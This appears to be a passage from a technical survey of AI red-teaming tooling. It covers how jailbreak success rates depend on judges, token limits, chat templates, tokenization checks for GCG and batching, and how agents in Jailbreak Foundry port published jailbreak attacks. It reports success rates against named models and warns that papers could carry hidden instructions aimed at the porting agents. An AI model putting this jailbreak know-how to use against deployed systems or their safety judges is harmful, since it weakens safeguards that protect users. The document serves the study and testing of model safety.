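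Judges sometimes give no usable verdict. Suppose the model judge above gives no verdict on ten of the 24 harmful replies it would otherwise have caught. The measured success rate is then 16 out of 90 graded replies, or 18%. Counting the missing verdicts as failed attacks would give 16%. Inspect leaves ungraded replies out of the average and reports how many it left out, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* page. Without that number, a reader couldn't tell that missing verdicts caused the fall from 26%.

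### Testing the judge

Microsoft's red team spent months collecting human verdicts on several hundred prompts and replies to measure how well its judges performed. A user can run a new judge on the same examples and compare the results. Microsoft warns that accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If only three replies in 100 are harmful, a judge that calls every reply harmless is 97% accurate.

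Song explains that a judge's class name isn't enough to identify it. The judge's behaviour also depends on its instructions, scoring guide, language model and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. PyRIT combines the settings that affect the judge's behaviour into a code and stores the test results under it. If a developer changes the instructions, the code changes, and the old accuracy figures no longer apply. Foolbox and CleverHans used version rules to deal with the same problem for attacks.

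In a multi-turn attack, a judge's mistakes also affect what the attack does next. PyRIT ends the attack as soon as the judge reports success. Suppose the judge wrongly reports success on 5% of harmless replies, independently each time. Over ten turns with harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A false alarm would stop the attack early, and the tester would not learn whether it could have succeeded later.

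An attack that searches for replies the judge marks as harmful may end up finding harmless replies that the judge mislabels. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had measured success with the same judge their attacks had optimized against, and they recommend keeping a separate judge for the final measurement.

HarmBench tested judges on three unusual kinds of reply: an initial refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers failed on these, so HarmBench came with its own trained judge. That judge agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). For copyrighted text, HarmBench uses a separate program that compares the output with the original.

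Beyer and colleagues collected 13 judges from earlier work in the package JudgeZoo, which can be used without the rest of AdversariaLLM. The package warns users if their set-up differs from the published one, such as by using another language model as the judge. Beyer and colleagues expect judges to be easier to standardize than attacks, since many researchers still write a new repository for each attack.

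### Where the reply stops

Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that the limit on how many tokens a model could generate could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, as measured by judges that matched words. Earlier papers had used different limits, and HarmBench fixed the limit at 512 tokens.

For the 100 replies, a short token limit can raise one judge's count and lower the other's. If 15 of the 50 refusals begin with a polite introduction and refuse only after 20 tokens, a limit of 20 cuts off the refusal, and the keyword judge's count rises from 42 to 57. The same limit leaves only the refusal in the eight replies that first refuse and then comply, so the model judge's count falls from 26 to 18 or fewer.

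Default limits on reply length still differ widely in current software. PyRIT's documentation gives a default of 20 new tokens for the target that runs a Hugging Face model locally and 400 for the target that calls one on a server. A tester who moves a model from one target to the other without setting the limit could mistake the effect of reply length for a difference in safety.

Giving every model the same token limit doesn't guarantee visible replies of similar length, because some models reason before answering. According to PyRIT's documentation, the limit on completion tokens for OpenAI's chat models includes reasoning as well as visible text. Under a limit of 512, a model that uses 500 tokens for reasoning would have only 12 left for its answer.

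AdversariaLLM's newer measurements cover other parts of the path from prompt to reply.

### From messages to tokens

A chat template converts a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model receives, adding markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A web service applies the template on its own servers, but when testers load the weights themselves, their software has to supply it. A template that differs from the one used in training can change how the model behaves. The missing pixel normalization described earlier causes a similar problem for image models.

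Beyer and colleagues found non-standard templates and incorrect end-of-turn markers in some models loaded through Hugging Face. They corrected these for every model in their toolbox, AdversariaLLM. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test can send different inputs on different days. AdversariaLLM stores every token the model receives, including those from the template, so other researchers can find such changes.

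Tokenization creates a subtler problem for attacks that search through tokens. Suppose a tokenizer knows the tokens "in", "put" and "input" and always uses the longest one that fits. The user's message ends in "in", and the attack proposes adding the token "put". Many attack programs check only the added part:

```python
def part_is_reachable(tokens):
    return encode(decode(tokens)) == tokens
```

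The token "put" passes a check that converts it to text and back, because the result is the same token. But when "put" follows "in", a web service receives the joined text "input" and turns it into a single token. The model never receives the two-token sequence that the attack tested, and nobody could produce that sequence by typing. AdversariaLLM runs the same check on the whole conversation, which catches tokens that merge across a boundary.

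Beyer and colleagues compared the two checks on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 runs of GCG. The full check caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing programs did, and this difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible.

The stricter check, together with other corrections to details such as misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. The check rejects more candidates, but it also keeps the search from spending time on prompts that can't work. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the check alone.

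The number of prompts that the software processes together can change a reply. When prompts in a batch have different lengths, the software has to add padding. In principle, a model that always chooses the most likely next token should give the same reply to a prompt in a batch as it gives to the prompt alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, ordinary batching reproduced the whole 256-token reply only 19% of the time. AdversariaLLM's own method raised this to 71%.

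### Comparing effort without ε

Image attacks usually have a perturbation budget, and TextAttack requires its changes to preserve meaning. Someone trying to make a chat model give a harmful reply can write almost anything, so comparisons have to limit the attacker's effort instead.

AdversariaLLM records the number of model runs, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, and it counts the search for a prompt separately from the collection of replies. One attack might use 1,000 runs to find a prompt and then need a single reply, while another might skip the search and collect 1,000 replies to slightly different prompts. Both use about the same number of runs, but the second sends far more messages to the target during the attack itself, which gives the service more chances to detect it.

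The number of replies per prompt also affects the success rate. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, a single reply will probably be harmless. With 100 independent replies, the chance of at least one harmful one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. HarmBench collects one reply per test case and always takes the most likely token. garak lets users set the number of replies per prompt, according to its command-line reference from October 2026. Success rates in two reports can therefore measure different things even when the judge, template and reply length are the same.

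### Turning papers into modules

Adding a published attack to a shared tool takes skilled work because there are so many settings to match. New jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, appear faster than maintainers can add them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to add these attacks.

Their system has a shared library, a group of agents and a fixed evaluation. The library defines a contract that every attack module has to meet: which methods it offers, what goes in and out, and which settings it has. The library also handles calls to models, retries, saved results and logs. Three agents then work from each paper:

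1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) extracts the algorithm, the prompt templates and the settings, and maps them onto the contract.
2. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the module and tests it until it runs.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the plan line by line and sends back a list of differences.

The coder and auditor repeat their work until the auditor accepts the module or they reach the maximum number of rounds. If the original researchers published working code, the agents use it to settle details that are unclear in the paper. Only the evaluation may determine whether the module succeeded.

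Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, 22 with the original code available and eight from the paper alone. Each reproduction took 28 minutes on average. They ran each module under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper, and success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

The modules were also shorter than the original programs. For the 22 attacks with published code, the total fell 58%, from 22,714 lines to 9,549. Fang and colleagues report that an average of 82.5% of each module's code was reused, but this counts all 2,014 lines of the shared library as part of every module, whether or not the attack uses them. The 26 separate modules contain 11,881 lines of their own, so if the library is counted once, about 14% of the whole collection is shared code. The 82.5% figure fairly describes how little code a developer has to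 add for a new attack, but it doesn't measure how much code someone has to maintain.

For the fixed evaluation, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with requests from the AdvBench collection and GPT-4o as the judge. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A tester with a small or old set of attacks could easily have missed that attack. Using one judge makes these results comparable, but if GPT-4o misjudges some kinds of reply, the error affects all of them.

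### What a matching average can hide

An average gap of 0.26 points doesn't mean that the typical module was that close. Some modules did much better than the published attack and others much worse, and the differences cancelled out. Ignoring their direction, the average gap is about 5.9 points. Six of the 30 attacks were off by more than ten:

| Attack | Published success rate | Reproduced | Gap in points |
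|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In a test of 50 requests with a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate would typically vary by nearly six points from run to run.

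The repair procedure also pushed the average gap upward. If a module's success rate was more than ten points below the published one, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, but modules that scored too high got no such check. Six attacks went through this repair, and their average gap beforehand was −16.2 points. With those earlier results, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.8 points instead of +0.26.

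A module that succeeds more often than the original attack can be as unfaithful as one that succeeds less often. Fang and colleagues attribute their SATA-MLM module's higher success rate partly to stronger retries, which the original lacked. The retries may make the module a better test of a model, just as AdvLib's port of APGD outperformed the original on ImageNet. But the module is a poor reproduction for comparing a new attack with the published SATA-MLM.

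Even identical success rates can come from different behaviour. If the original attack succeeds on requests 1 to 50 out of 100 and the module succeeds on requests 51 to 100, both score 50% but never succeed on the same request. For three of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues also replaced the original human judges with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is more lenient, a weaker module could still match the original success rate. They checked the modules in other ways too, including by manually comparing how the attacks work. Using one judge for both the original code and the module, and publishing its verdict on each request, would test the match more directly.

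### Do cheap ports replace a maintained library?

When an agent can write an attack in 28 minutes, a large collection of ready-made attacks is no longer a strong reason to maintain a library. A tester could have an agent write the five attacks a project needs and delete them afterwards. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a commercial agent that goes further, taking a goal in plain language, assembling and running the test, and writing the report, so users don't have to learn the tool's interface.

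The agents in Jailbreak Foundry still depended on shared code, however. The coder built each module to the contract, and the auditor checked the module against it. The contract also let every finished module run against all ten models. Easier porting makes such a contract more valuable, because one well-tested interface can now serve many more attacks. It also reduces the value of the hand-written code for each attack.

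Agents also wrote more successful attack modules when they had the original researchers' code. On five attacks, modules written from the paper alone had an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% for those written with access to the code. The published average was 77.0%. For the GTA attack, access to the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. If researchers stopped releasing working code on the assumption that agents could rebuild it, the agents' results would probably get worse. Models newer than those from 2025 may narrow this gap.

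The contract also limits what the agents can add. Jailbreak Foundry covers only text attacks that don't need the model's internals. GCG and similar attacks would need access to gradients, and attacks with images would need other judges. The agents can't change the shared library, so a person has to extend it for an attack that doesn't fit. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or its code could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agents. Someone has to treat both as untrusted and check the agents' output.

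A common environment is a weaker alternative to a common interface. *BlackIce* (2025) provides a Docker image for AI red-teaming tools. This could spare testers many of the installation problems that Košťál and Jureček had with malware generators, but two tools can still use different judges or reply lengths.

To test this directly, agents could port the same papers several times, following a shared contract for some versions and writing others as independent scripts. Testers would then run every version on the same requests and models, with the same judge and number of attempts, and compare the verdicts for each request. If the independent scripts agreed with one another and with the original code as often as the contract-based modules did, the contract would add convenience but not accuracy.

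Testing whether upkeep is worthwhile would take longer. A year later, one group could repair the old attack modules to work with current model services while another had agents rewrite them from the papers. Both groups would also run their versions on an archived model with public weights. If rewriting cost less than repair and the attacks still gave the old results, few people would need a maintained collection. If the results changed with each rewrite, researchers would need fixed, maintained versions to compare models from year to year.
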